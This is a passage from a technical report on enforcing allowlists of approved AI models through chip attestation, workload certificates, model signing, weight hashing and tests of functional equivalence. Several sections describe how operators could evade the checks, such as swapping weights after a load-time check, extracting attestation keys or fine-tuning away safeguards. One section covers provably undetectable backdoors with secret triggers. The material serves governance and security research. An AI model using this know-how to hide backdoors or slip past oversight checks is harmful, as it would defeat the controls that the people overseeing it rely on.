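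Firmware is much harder for the operator to change, because secure boot rejects unsigned versions and rollback protection rejects old ones by comparing the version number with one in secure memory. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a firmware update could repurpose parts of existing accelerators that now handle computing, networking or memory. This is the only option in the table that could put a check inside chips already in use without new hardware. But it would need the manufacturer's help and would rely on whatever physical protection the chips already have. Outside auditors would find it hard to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does. Owners could also decline to install the update unless their chips stopped working without it.

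The guarantee processor is a secure companion chip in a design called FlexHEG, for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". It monitors the accelerator, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. Outsiders could inspect the processor's open-source design for back doors, and it would accept new rules only if enough of the designated parties approved them.

In the strongest version that Petrie and Aarne describe, the guarantee processor sits on the path of data into and out of the accelerator, so it can block data as well as observe it. This design would not depend on the accelerator's internal workings being trustworthy. One way to build it is to replace the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to other machines. A third party might be able to do this without the accelerator manufacturer's help. A device there could check weights that arrive over the network,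 but weights loaded from a disk in the same server might take another route and need a separate check.

Another option is to plug the processor into a spare slot in the server and let it read the accelerator's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated operator might fake the readings, which pass through several other components, and that NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks outside devices from reading the memory. The mode that an allowlist would use for attestation therefore interferes with this kind of inspection.

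They wanted such devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-center construction. They suggested that the added cost should be about 1–2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulation required the device. Their report mentions a prototype that measures power use, which falls far short of recognizing a model and blocking it.

A dedicated circuit inside the accelerator would get the most reliable data, because signals that never leave the chip are much harder for an attacker to alter. It would also take the longest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add such hardware to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for frontier development, or roughly four to eight years in total. Older chips could still run many open-weight models long after that, so an effective allowlist could take longer. Because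 a fixed circuit can't be patched, designers would probably use it for stable tasks, such as hashing and checking signatures, and keep the list of approved models where they could update it.

AI companies may want some of this hardware for themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable state attackers. It calls for accelerators that run only authorized, signed code in the areas that hold a company's most sensitive weights. According to the draft, current chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, the accelerator relies on the CPU's sealed area to isolate memory and verify code, instead of controlling both itself. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which users do not have to trust the CPU.

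The draft standard would let a company restrict its own machines to programs it chooses to sign. But if manufacturers built accelerators to meet the standard, an allowlist would need less new hardware, because the chips could already reject unsigned programs without the host's cooperation.

### Workload certificates

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending attestation from a chip's firmware to the work the chip does. The paper considers agreements between rival states about very large uses of AI, involving thousands of chips for several months. Each state would want evidence about the other's models without either having to reveal its secrets. To provide this evidence, the paper proposes, among other measures, workload certificates, which are signed records of what each chip has processed.

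The operator, or prover, first declares which model, code and data it will use. For a chatbot, the declaration could consist of hashes of the weights and inference code, plus a plan showing which chip will hold which part of the model. The hashes commit the prover to a specific version without revealing the contents.

System software on the chips then compares the declaration with what the prover loads. Secure boot and attestation have already verified this low-level software, which has access to the chip's kernels and memory. If the two match, the chip signs a certificate with a key that traces back to its root of trust. The verifier can later check the signature and ask for tests on the model with that hash. If a model must pass certain safety tests before wide deployment, the verifier can use the certificates to check that the chips ran the model that passed.

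The certificates from different chips must also be consistent with each other. If a trillion-weight model occupies 25 H100s, each chip can certify only its own slice of the model and the numbers it exchanges with neighbouring chips. An operator might connect 24 certified chips to an uncertified one that changes the results. To prevent this, the chips need to authenticate each other, and the record of what one chip sent must match the record of what the next one received.

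The hardest part is comparing what the operator declared with what is in memory. The contents of memory rarely look like the original file, even when the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could disguise a model as something else, which raises the separate problem of telling weights from other data. Baker and colleagues list among the open research problems how trustworthy system software can verify the code and find the model and data in memory despite deliberate disguise.

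A certificate also covers only the work that someone declared. A chip might have valid certificates for 20 hours of the day and none for the other four. Baker and colleagues therefore separate verifying declared work from searching for undeclared work, which includes looking for hidden data centers. They would back up the chips' records with power meters, devices that intercept network traffic, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

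The same machinery could enforce an allowlist if the system software blocked any workload whose declared model is not on the list. It would then control what runs as well as record it. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that also serve as enforcement tools. They suggest, for example, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

They are optimistic that the technical problems can be solved, because they found a plausible approach to every challenge they identified. But they expect that determined states could get around the checks on and beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress. No one can say how well the plans work until they have been built and tested against skilled opponents.

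### Checks after the model has loaded

A check made when a model loads shows only what was in memory at that moment. NVIDIA says its attestation typically happens once, at start-up, which makes sense for a user who has no reason to attack their own software. But an operator trying to evade an allowlist could load an approved model, pass the check and then change the weights in memory.

One defence is to lock the memory that holds the weights. In confidential mode, the H100 already reserves most of its memory (90% in Gu and colleagues' example) as a region that outside devices cannot access directly. This keeps the host out, but the user's own kernels still need to work on the data inside. An allowlist would need a stricter lock that let kernels read the approved weights but not overwrite them.

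The chip could also hash its memory repeatedly, at times the operator cannot predict. The length of each check would depend mostly on hashing speed. According to VentureBeat, a Blackwell GPU can read its memory at about 8 terabytes per second, so it would need at least a hundredth of a second to read 80 gigabytes of weights, many of which it reads anyway when running the model. But a small processor that hashed one gigabyte per second would need 80 seconds, long enough for an operator to swap weights in and out. Fast checks would therefore probably need dedicated circuitry.

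Repeatedly measuring the weights suits inference, where they should stay the same. During training they change at every step, so the chip would have nothing fixed to compare them with. Even during inference, the measurement could miss an adapter, because it occupies a different part of memory.

Re-execution checks the outputs instead of the memory. The operator logs inputs and outputs, and the verifier reruns a random sample of the inputs through the approved model on trusted machines and compares the results. If the operator secretly used another model for a share *q* of the outputs, the chance that a random sample of *n* outputs includes at least one from that model is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 1%, a sample of 500 gives a chance of about 99.3%.

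The verifier can sample only logged work, so it also needs to know that the log is complete. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with the total amount of computing, estimated from measurements such as power consumption. They also want tests for code and data that an operator has designed to fool partial re-execution. Even with these additions, the method finds violations only after they happen, so it can support an allowlist but can't replace blocking unapproved models at loading.

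An honest operator's outputs also may not match the verifier's exactly. Many systems choose words partly at random, but the verifier can reproduce those choices if the operator records the starting value for the random numbers. Rounding is harder to reproduce. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

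A model performs billions of such additions, and different chips divide them up differently. Even on one chip, the order may depend on how many users' requests the software processes together and which kernel it uses. In its performance tests, NVIDIA used a tool that times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but a language model chooses each fragment of text by comparing scores, and a tiny difference can change the choice when two candidates are almost tied. The model then continues from different text, so two runs with identical weights can produce quite different answers.

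Baker and colleagues examine how to make inference reproducible. In principle, the operator and the verifier could get identical results by using the same type of chip, the same kernels and the same grouping of requests, but they would have to give up some of the adjustments that make inference fast. Alternatively, the verifier could feed the logged answer back through the approved model and check that every fragment was one the model might reasonably have chosen. This avoids the problem of diverging texts, but it needs a tolerance loose enough for honest operators to pass and strict enough to catch a slightly altered model.

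### Physical access

An allowlist would have to hold against the company that buys the accelerator, which can keep it for years in a building it controls. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the threats that NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to withstand include software attacks, basic physical attacks such as eavesdropping on the connections between components, attacks on the cryptography, attempts to reinstall older software, and the replaying of old data. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are outside its scope. Researchers with physical access have broken the confidential-computing protections of commercial processors.

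These limits are easier to accept when a cloud company with a reputation to protect handles a customer's data. An owner trying to get around an allowlist could practise attacks on spare chips and would have no customer to answer to. Anyone who extracted a chip's attestation key could also sign false reports until NVIDIA found out and revoked the certificate.

Petrie and Aarne's secure enclosure is meant to deal with such owners, and it would need to be stronger to block unapproved work than to verify past work. For verification, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could secretly open a large number of devices. Those signs would not deter an owner who no longer cares about being caught. To enforce a rule on future work, the enclosure would have to detect the attack and permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker bypassed the check or extracted the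 keys.

Such a mechanism would also have to avoid false alarms, and Petrie and Aarne include this in their design requirements. If each year it produced one false alarm per 10,000 chips, it would destroy ten working accelerators in a data center with 100,000.

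## Identifying a model by the hash of its weights

Wherever the check takes place, it must identify the model the machine is about to run. The most direct way is to compare the model's hash with a list of approved hashes. Publishers already hash and sign models so that customers can detect tampering, and a signing authority could use much the same tools.

### How publishers sign models today

The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS treats a model as a bundle of related files. Besides the weights, the bundle usually includes a configuration file describing the architecture and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works on. The publisher's software hashes every file, lists the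 hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the publisher's private key. The manifest and signature go into a small separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's files.

The recipient's software checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files again and confirms that every hash matches the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM language model. Verification fails after the user deletes the configuration file, even though the weights are intact.

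NVIDIA uses OMS for NGC, its online catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025. These include a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1, so signing already works for large models. NVIDIA is more cautious in its security documentation, where it writes that it has "started signing" models in the catalogue and eventually aims to sign them all. Google has tried OMS on Kaggle, its site for data scientists. In the prototype OpenSSF describes, Kaggle automatically signs models when their authors upload them.

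None of this restricts what a GPU can run. Customers choose whether to verify signatures, and an unsigned model runs just as well. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) suggests that organizations use signatures to filter which models run on their own machines. Each organization would write its own allowlist and could drop it at any time.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on a model proves only its origin and integrity. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on how the developer trained it. Signing does not guarantee safety either, because any hidden flaw in the model when the publisher signed it is also in every verified copy. An insider could also tamper with a model between training and signing, so the coalition recommends signing as early as possible.

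Signers can attach other claims to a model, such as how they made it, what inputs they used, or how it scored on a test. An authority's approval would be a claim of this sort, for example that the model passed a safety evaluation. Cryptography can tie that claim to the authority and to one exact set of files, but it can't improve the evaluation itself.

The authority would also have to decide which files its approval covers. An OMS manifest can include everything in the model's folder, even training logs, but then editing a log would make the model unapproved. If the approval covered only the weights, an operator could change the tokenizer or configuration, which also affect what the model does. A sensible rule would cover exactly the files that affect the output. The coalition's approach allows this, because a verifier can limit its check to the files it uses.

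### One bit in 140 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. If someone flipped the lowest bit of a single weight in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a value of 0.02002 would become 0.02014.

When the model runs, it multiplies that weight by one input and adds the result to thousands of other products, so rounding will often erase the difference. At most, the change might alter which word the model picks when two scores are almost tied. For practical purposes it is the same model, but about half of the 256 bits in its SHA-256 hash change, and comparing the two hashes doesn't show that the files are nearly identical.

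The authority could not solve this problem by listing the hash of every variant. A model with 70 billion weights has 70 billion variants that differ from it only in the lowest bit of one weight. At 32 bytes each, their hashes would take up 2.24 terabytes, 16 times as much as the model. Flipping the lowest bits of two weights gives another 2.45 × 10²¹ variants. Flipping the lowest bits of any combination of weights gives 2 to the power of 70 billion possibilities, a number with about 21 billion digits.

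Nearly all of these variants should behave much like the original. Flipping the lowest bit of a bfloat16 weight normally changes its value by less than 1%. Quantizing a model to 4 bits changes most weights by more than that, and the model is usually still useful.

### How long hashing takes

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has published timings for an early version of its model-signing tool. On a server with 48 virtual processors, the tool verified a 14-gigabyte model in 11.8 seconds. When it divided the files into one-gigabyte pieces and hashed them in parallel, verification took 1.8 seconds. These figures come from a single run. If the time grows in proportion to size, the 140-gigabyte model would take about two minutes without dividing the files and 18 seconds with it. On a machine with only two virtual processors, both methods took about two minutes for the 14-gigabyte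 model, which implies about 20 minutes for the larger one.

The disk can also be the bottleneck. Schrock (2025), in *add shard benchmark experiment*, timed the hashing of a 2.2-terabyte copy of Llama 3.1 405B, split into pieces of different sizes. It took about 1,940 seconds at almost every piece size, because the processors were waiting for the disk. (The output gives no unit, but only seconds would make sense.) At that rate, 140 gigabytes would again take about two minutes. The machine has to read the file anyway to run the model, so hashing the data as it is read could add little time.

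A two-minute wait hardly matters for a server that runs one model for weeks, but it matters more for a cloud service that starts extra copies of a model whenever demand rises. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) raise this concern in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* and propose hashing on the GPU instead. This would also shorten the time between check and use, when an attacker could alter weights that the CPU has already verified.

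Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built and tested *Sentry*, a system that hashes a model's weights on a GPU. With SHA-256, an NVIDIA A100 hashed a model with 1.6 billion weights up to 52 times as fast as a CPU did. Part of the gain came from working in parallel, since the CPU in the comparison hashed the model as one stream.

Both the GPU system and Sigstore's faster method depend on dividing the model into pieces. Gan and Ghodsi arrange the pieces in a Merkle tree, or tree of hashes. The software hashes each piece separately, then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The authority needs to sign only the root.

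The blocks don't depend on each other, so many processors can hash them at once. The tree also lets a chip check part of a model. If the 140-gigabyte model is split into 140 one-gigabyte blocks, the chip can check any one of them without reading the other 139 gigabytes. It hashes the block and combines the result with at most eight other hashes on the way up to the root. The operator can supply those hashes, because a false one would produce the wrong root.

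A plain list of hashes allows partial checks too, but it gets long if the blocks are small. Schrock estimated that the list for the 405-billion-weight Llama would take up about 700 megabytes with one-megabyte blocks and half a megabyte with two-gigabyte blocks. With a tree, the chip needs to store only the 32-byte root, however small the blocks are.

### Harmless operations that change the bytes

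People routinely change far more than one bit of a model's file for legitimate reasons, while leaving the model's behaviour the same or nearly so. According to Spoczynski and Melara, someone must measure and sign the model again after any fine-tuning, quantization or pruning (removing weights that contribute little).

Today's signing tools handle these changes by treating every version as a separate model. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to verify a copy of Llama 3.1 70B. The customer first finds the "profile" in use, whose name records details such as the numerical precision and how many GPUs share the model. The customer then looks up which version in the catalogue the profile uses and downloads that version's signature. Even a small repair needs a new signature. The version in the example is tagged "bf16-tool-calling-fix", apparently because it repairs the way the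 model calls other software.

An allowlist could avoid some of this work by hashing a standard form of the weights instead of the file. The authority would specify one exact way to write out a model. For example, it could list the tables in alphabetical order with their dimensions, store the numbers row by row and omit anything specific to the file format. The authority would also have to fix the block size, because dividing the same data differently gives a different root. Any two files containing the same numbers in the same tables would then have the same hash.

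| Operation | What changes | Would a standard form give the same hash? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion between file formats | Packaging and the order of the tables | Yes, if the numbers stay the same |
| Splitting across chips | Which numbers each chip receives | Yes, if the chips can combine their hashes in the agreed way |
| Compiler rearrangement | Layout in memory, and sometimes the numbers | Only if the chip can reverse the changes exactly |
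| Quantization | Nearly every stored number | No |
| Merging an adapter | Many or all of the numbers in the affected tables | No |

File formats are the easiest case. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions that model hubs may offer the same model in several formats. Converting each file to a standard form before hashing could give them all the same hash. This could also work for weights converted from 16 to 32 bits, since that conversion preserves every value. Converting from 32 to 16 bits generally rounds the numbers and so changes the hash.

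Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes the tables of weights after they reach the GPU's memory, so the original file format should not matter. It produced identical hashes on four types of NVIDIA GPU. However, it gets each table's location from PyTorch, the software that loaded the model, and it depends on the user running the check being honest. An allowlist would have to work even with dishonest users, so the chip would need its own reliable way to find the tables.

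Hashing a model is harder when it is split across chips. The 140-gigabyte model would fit on two H100s. If each held half of the layers, each could hash its own half, and the two hashes could form the top of the tree. But software often divides every table, giving each chip some of the rows or columns. The blocks of the tree would then have to match that division, or the chips would have to exchange data before hashing. The authority could sign a separate root for each of the most common ways of dividing a model.

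A compiler, the software that prepares a model for a particular chip, may rearrange the weights to make the arithmetic faster. If it only reorders numbers or adds zeros to fill out a table, the chip can undo the changes before hashing. Some compilers also do part of the arithmetic in advance, for example by multiplying a fixed scaling factor into the weights. Rounding can then make the original values impossible to recover exactly.

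Quantization discards information, so converting a 4-bit copy to a standard form cannot recover the 16-bit original. The authority could instead repeat the quantization, if the person who made the copy named the tool and settings and the tool always gives the same result. It would run the tool on the approved weights and sign the copy if the hashes match. This would avoid measuring how similar the two models are, but the authority would still have to decide whether that kind of conversion is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI's provenance claims, which record the process and inputs behind a model, could supply the details needed to repeat the conversion.

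The same method would work for merging an adapter. Before the merge, a chip could hash the original table *W* and the adapter's tables *B* and *A* separately and find all three on the list. After the merge, it has only *W* + *BA*, whose hash matches none of them. The merged model should behave like the approved pair apart from small rounding differences, and the authority could confirm its origin by repeating the merge. If the authority has never approved the adapter, this check would show only where the new weights came from.

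### Too weak for a blocklist and too strict for an allowlist

Flipping one bit in a banned model's weights changes its hash, so the altered copy gets past a blocklist of hashes. The authority could add each altered copy it found, but making another takes almost no work, so the blocklist would stop only people who had not tried to avoid it.

A strict allowlist does not have this weakness. Someone could alter an unapproved model endlessly without producing a hash that is on the list. The hash is about as reliable a test as possible of whether a file is exactly the one the authority approved.

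A hash check's mistakes are rejections of harmless models. If a company compresses an approved model to fit a cheaper GPU, the chip refuses the new file just as it would refuse a dangerous model. These refusals would be common, because many people don't run the developer's original file. In a review of open-source AI on its site, Hugging Face (2026) observes that individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models now influence much of what typical users can run. Under a strict allowlist, each of their versions would need its own approval.

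The authority could reduce the number of refusals by approving common versions in advance. Suppose people use a model at five levels of precision, in three file formats and with four ways of splitting it across chips. That makes 60 combinations, which a good standard form would reduce to five. But different quantization tools and settings produce different weights even at the same precision, and every fine-tuned model is new, so the authority would still have a long queue of derivatives to review.

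Users and developers would therefore press for a looser test that accepts any model close enough to an approved one. Such a test would have to accept a 4-bit copy, in which nearly every weight has changed, but reject a copy fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, in which the weights may have changed much less.

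## Deciding when two models count as the same

To extend one approval to many files, an authority needs a definition of "the same model" that does not depend on the exact bytes. The strictest such definition is exact functional equivalence, which requires that the approved model *f* and the new model *g* satisfy *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every possible input *x*. This would admit a file that holds the same model in a different arrangement, but it would exclude a 4-bit copy, because rounding the weights changes at least some of the outputs.

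An allowlist therefore needs a looser kind of functional equivalence, in which *g* behaves enough like *f* to share its approval. There are four main ways to define "enough".

| Test | What the authority examines | Condition for sharing the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | The stored numbers | The total difference between the weights of *f* and *g* is below a limit |
| Output comparison | Answers to a set of inputs | ‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖ ≤ ε for the inputs tested, where ε is the tolerance |
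| Safety properties | Results on named safety tests | *g* passes every test that *f* had to pass |
| Shared lineage | Where the weights came from | Someone made *g* by training or editing *f* |

Weight distance and lineage are evidence about behaviour only if models with similar or related weights reliably behave alike. The other two tests measure behaviour directly, but only on the inputs tested.

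If the authority tolerates small changes, it also has to decide which model to compare each new version with. Suppose it accepts changes of up to 1% from the last version it approved. Fifty changes of 1% in the same direction could then add up to a change of about 50%, even though every version passed the check. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this drift.

### Distance between weights

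To measure the distance between two models of the same shape, software subtracts each weight in one from the matching weight in the other, squares the differences, adds them up within each layer and takes the square root. It then adds the results for all the layers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes this measure and also uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. A cosine of 1 means the lists are proportional, and unrelated models usually score close to 0.

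A very small network shows how distance can mislead. It has one input and two hidden units, which are units between the input and the output:

*f*(*x*) = 1 · max(0, 3*x*) + 4 · max(0, −*x*)

The first unit multiplies the input by 3, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and passes it on with a weight of 1. The second unit does the same with weights of −1 and 4. An input of 2 gives 6, and an input of −2 gives 8.

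Swapping the two units only reorders the sum, so every output stays the same. But the list of weights changes from (3, 1, −1, 4) to (−1, 4, 3, 1). The differences are 4, −3, −4 and 3, so the distance between the two lists is √50, or about 7.1. A network with all four weights set to zero, which always outputs zero, is only √27, or about 5.2, from the original, so this measure rates it a closer match than the swapped network, which is exactly equivalent.

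*Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits Hecht-Nielsen with observing this symmetry in 1990. It applies to every hidden layer, and the number of possible orderings for a layer with 4,096 units has about 13,000 digits. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes another symmetry for units like those in the example. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Using 100 would change the first unit's weights from 3 and 1 to 300 and 0.01. The outputs would stay the same, but the distance would be about 297.

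An authority could undo many of these changes before measuring. Zhu and colleagues, for example, pair each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. Undoing the changes would make the test less likely to reject an equivalent model.

The opposite mistake, accepting a model whose behaviour has changed in an important way, is harder to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report*'s 2025 update found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo a model's safeguards. Light fine-tuning can leave the weights almost unchanged. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), an open tool for tracing models' origins, found a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the fine-tuned model Nous-Hermes and its parent, Llama 2 7B. The similarity between a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B and the original was lower, at 0.998.

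If the overall size of the weights stays the same, these figures correspond to a change of about 2% for the fine-tuned model and 6% for the compressed copy. A limit loose enough to accept the compressed copy would also accept a change as small as the fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir report that 4-bit rounding and light fine-tuning produce overlapping similarity scores, so their tool can mistake one for the other. They did not test whether Nous-Hermes had become less safe.

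The distance between two models' weights is a poor guide to whether they count as the same, because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. Rounding errors are scattered across the weights, so many of them cancel out when the model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. Fine-tuning instead moves the weights together towards a particular change in behaviour.

### Comparing outputs on a sample

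A tester can avoid these problems by ignoring the weights and comparing what the models do. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use a simple measure of agreement. They give both models the same *T* prompts and compare the first token, or fragment of text, that each produces:

*μ* = (number of prompts on which the first tokens match) / *T*

If 9,800 of 10,000 first tokens match, *μ* is 0.98. A tester could also compare whole answers, or the scores the models give each possible token. Some tolerance is necessary because even identical weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

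Suppose two models agree on all 10,000 prompts in a random sample. If their true rate of disagreement is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 0.0003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the models disagree on no more than 0.03% of such prompts. After *n* matches with no mismatch, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

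Even at this low rate, the two models could differ on 300 requests a day in a service that handles a million. The bound also holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. If the tester drew the sample from ordinary conversations, the result would provide little evidence about how the models compare on requests for help with a cyberattack.

A model with its safeguards removed may answer ordinary questions much as before and differ mainly on requests the original would have refused. If such requests make up one in 10,000 prompts in the sampled population, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The tester can fix this by drawing a separate sample of dangerous requests, but has to know which kinds to include.

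Overall agreement also doesn't show where the disagreements fall. An honest 4-bit copy and a tampered model might each differ from the original on 2% of first tokens, giving both a *μ* of 0.98. The honest copy might mostly choose other words of similar meaning, while the tampered model's differences might all be in its answers to dangerous requests.

### Rare triggers and undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. It would take about three billion matching samples to bound the rate of disagreement between two models at one in a billion. Someone planting a backdoor could also choose a trigger that practically never appears in normal use, such as a long random string,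 and then no feasible sample would be large enough.

Searching for triggers more cleverly than by random sampling can also fail, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have left a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

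The first of their two main results covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Its maker can add a backdoor that depends on a digital signature, so only someone with the secret key can produce an input that triggers it. Without the key, an efficient tester who can only query the original and altered models cannot find any input on which they differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures in a reasonable time, and an allowlist relies on the same kind of assumption.

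This result doesn't cover a tester who can inspect the model's weights and code, where the added mechanism might be visible. The second result does, but only for two much simpler kinds of model. One uses a technique called random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random. In both cases, the maker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

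Goldwasser and colleagues' first result means that a tester can't guarantee that two models are equivalent using queries alone, however many prompts the tester tries. They also show that backdoors of the first kind can survive further training, so an operator can't count on fine-tuning to remove one. They did not prove that someone can hide a backdoor in a large language model from a tester with access to its weights.

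They discuss two defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The maker could prove that it followed the agreed training procedure, using random numbers from a source it does not control. Or the user could add random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger, though this works only if the user knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

### How hard it is to prove equivalence

A proof that two models agree on every input would remove the need for sampling, and such proofs exist for simple networks. The two-unit example uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Subtracting one ReLU network from another gives a third network, which outputs zero everywhere if the first two are equivalent. For networks with one hidden layer, an algorithm can quickly determine whether all the bends in this difference cancel out. If they do, the difference is a straight line or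 its equivalent in more dimensions, and checking one more point than there are inputs is enough to tell whether it is zero everywhere. The example has one input, so two points would be enough.

A second hidden layer makes the problem much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding exact equivalence is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one. It takes only one input with different outputs to show that two networks differ, but nobody knows a comparably short way to show, for every equivalent pair, that they always agree. An efficient method for a coNP-complete problem could be adapted to many other problems that researchers have been unable to solve efficiently for decades, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

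The difficulty comes from the number of cases. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, and as long as the same units stay on, the network is a linear function that is easy to check. But each added unit doubles the number of conceivable on-off patterns, which reaches about 10⁹⁰ with 300 units.

Allowing a tolerance does not make the problem easier in general. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks' outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a given range is also coNP-complete.

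Checking a single model for a safety property can be just as hard. According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), deciding whether any permitted input can produce a specified kind of output is NP-hard, even for networks with just one layer. An authority would face this question if it wanted proof that no prompt could produce a forbidden answer.

These results concern the worst case, and many particular pairs of models are easy to compare. Anyone who knows how the units were rearranged can confirm that a reordered copy is equivalent. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a fast test for some three-layer networks. The test requires the layers' shape to meet a "bottleneck" condition and the weights to be "generic", which means free of special coincidences. Without the bottleneck, the problem is again coNP-hard. A dishonest developer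 might choose weights with such coincidences, so the authority couldn't assume that the weights were generic.

Verification tools work on networks far smaller than the largest language models, and usually over a narrow range of inputs, such as small changes to one image. No known tool can prove that two large language models agree on all prompts, so an authority would have to rely on tests, or on knowing exactly how someone made one model from the other.

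### Certifying properties instead of bytes

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when manufacturers began to fit personal computers with security chips that supported remote attestation. A company could use a chip's report to decide whether to send the computer a film or a document. In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble argued in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that the company cared whether the computer had certain properties, such as keeping programs separate from each other, rather than exactly which software it ran.

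They warned that companies would never check every combination of operating system and updates. Companies would accept a few popular configurations, shutting out users of alternatives such as Linux even if their computers were just as secure. A routine update could also change the hash and lock users out of their own data. An allowlist of model hashes could similarly affect small developers and people who compress or repair models.

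In one proposal, a trusted third party would examine each configuration and issue a signed certificate linking its hash to a property. The computer's security chip would check that the certificate matched the software actually running, and would then report only the property. Many different configurations could share one property, and the third party could withdraw a certificate if someone found a flaw.

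For AI models, the certificate might link a file's hash to a statement such as "passed safety standard 3". A fine-tuned model and its parent could have different hashes but equivalent certificates. Sadeghi and Stüble also describe cryptographic proofs that show a configuration is on an approved list without revealing which one it is. A company could use such a proof to show an inspector that its secret model is approved.

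But someone still has to determine whether each configuration has the property. Sadeghi and Stüble assign this task to the third party, so the verifier needs to know less. They concede that it is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice, and their paper does not cover how to do it.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, tried to automate part of that judgement. They point out that a program with 20 optional patches has over a million possible versions, even if installation order makes no difference. A list of approved hashes would therefore always be out of date. They proposed running programs inside a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that can inspect a program's code and monitor its behaviour. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, contrasts this with Sadeghi and Stüble's approach of translating properties into particular configurations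 and back.

The virtual machine could confirm, for example, that a program uses a restricted interface with no access to the wider network. It could also run a test supplied by the remote party and report the result. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype and two applications. The virtual machine itself still needed a hash and a signature, but one approved virtual machine could attest to many different programs.

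This works because the programs are in a form, such as Java bytecode, that preserves information about their structure. Haldar and colleagues note that ordinary machine code has too little of this information for their method. A table of weights has even less, since no row is labelled as the part that refuses dangerous requests.

Running a supplied test carries over better. Trusted software could run a fixed set of safety tests on a model when it loads, and attest to the score. For instance, the authority might require a model to refuse at least 99% of 2,000 requests for help with biological weapons. This test improves on every measure of similarity because a model could pass it without resembling any approved model. A model that had lost its safeguards would also fail, even if its weights were very close to the original's.

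The authority would have to choose the properties carefully, because a model could keep the listed properties but lose others. A fine-tuned model might still refuse all 2,000 direct requests but be easier to jailbreak. The requests would also have to stay secret, or developers could train a model to refuse those 2,000 and little else.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

Lineage tests check whether someone made one model from another. Developers want to use them to detect people who copy a model and claim to have trained their own. Public records are little help, because a model's page on Hugging Face need not name its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of models on the site have no documented parent.

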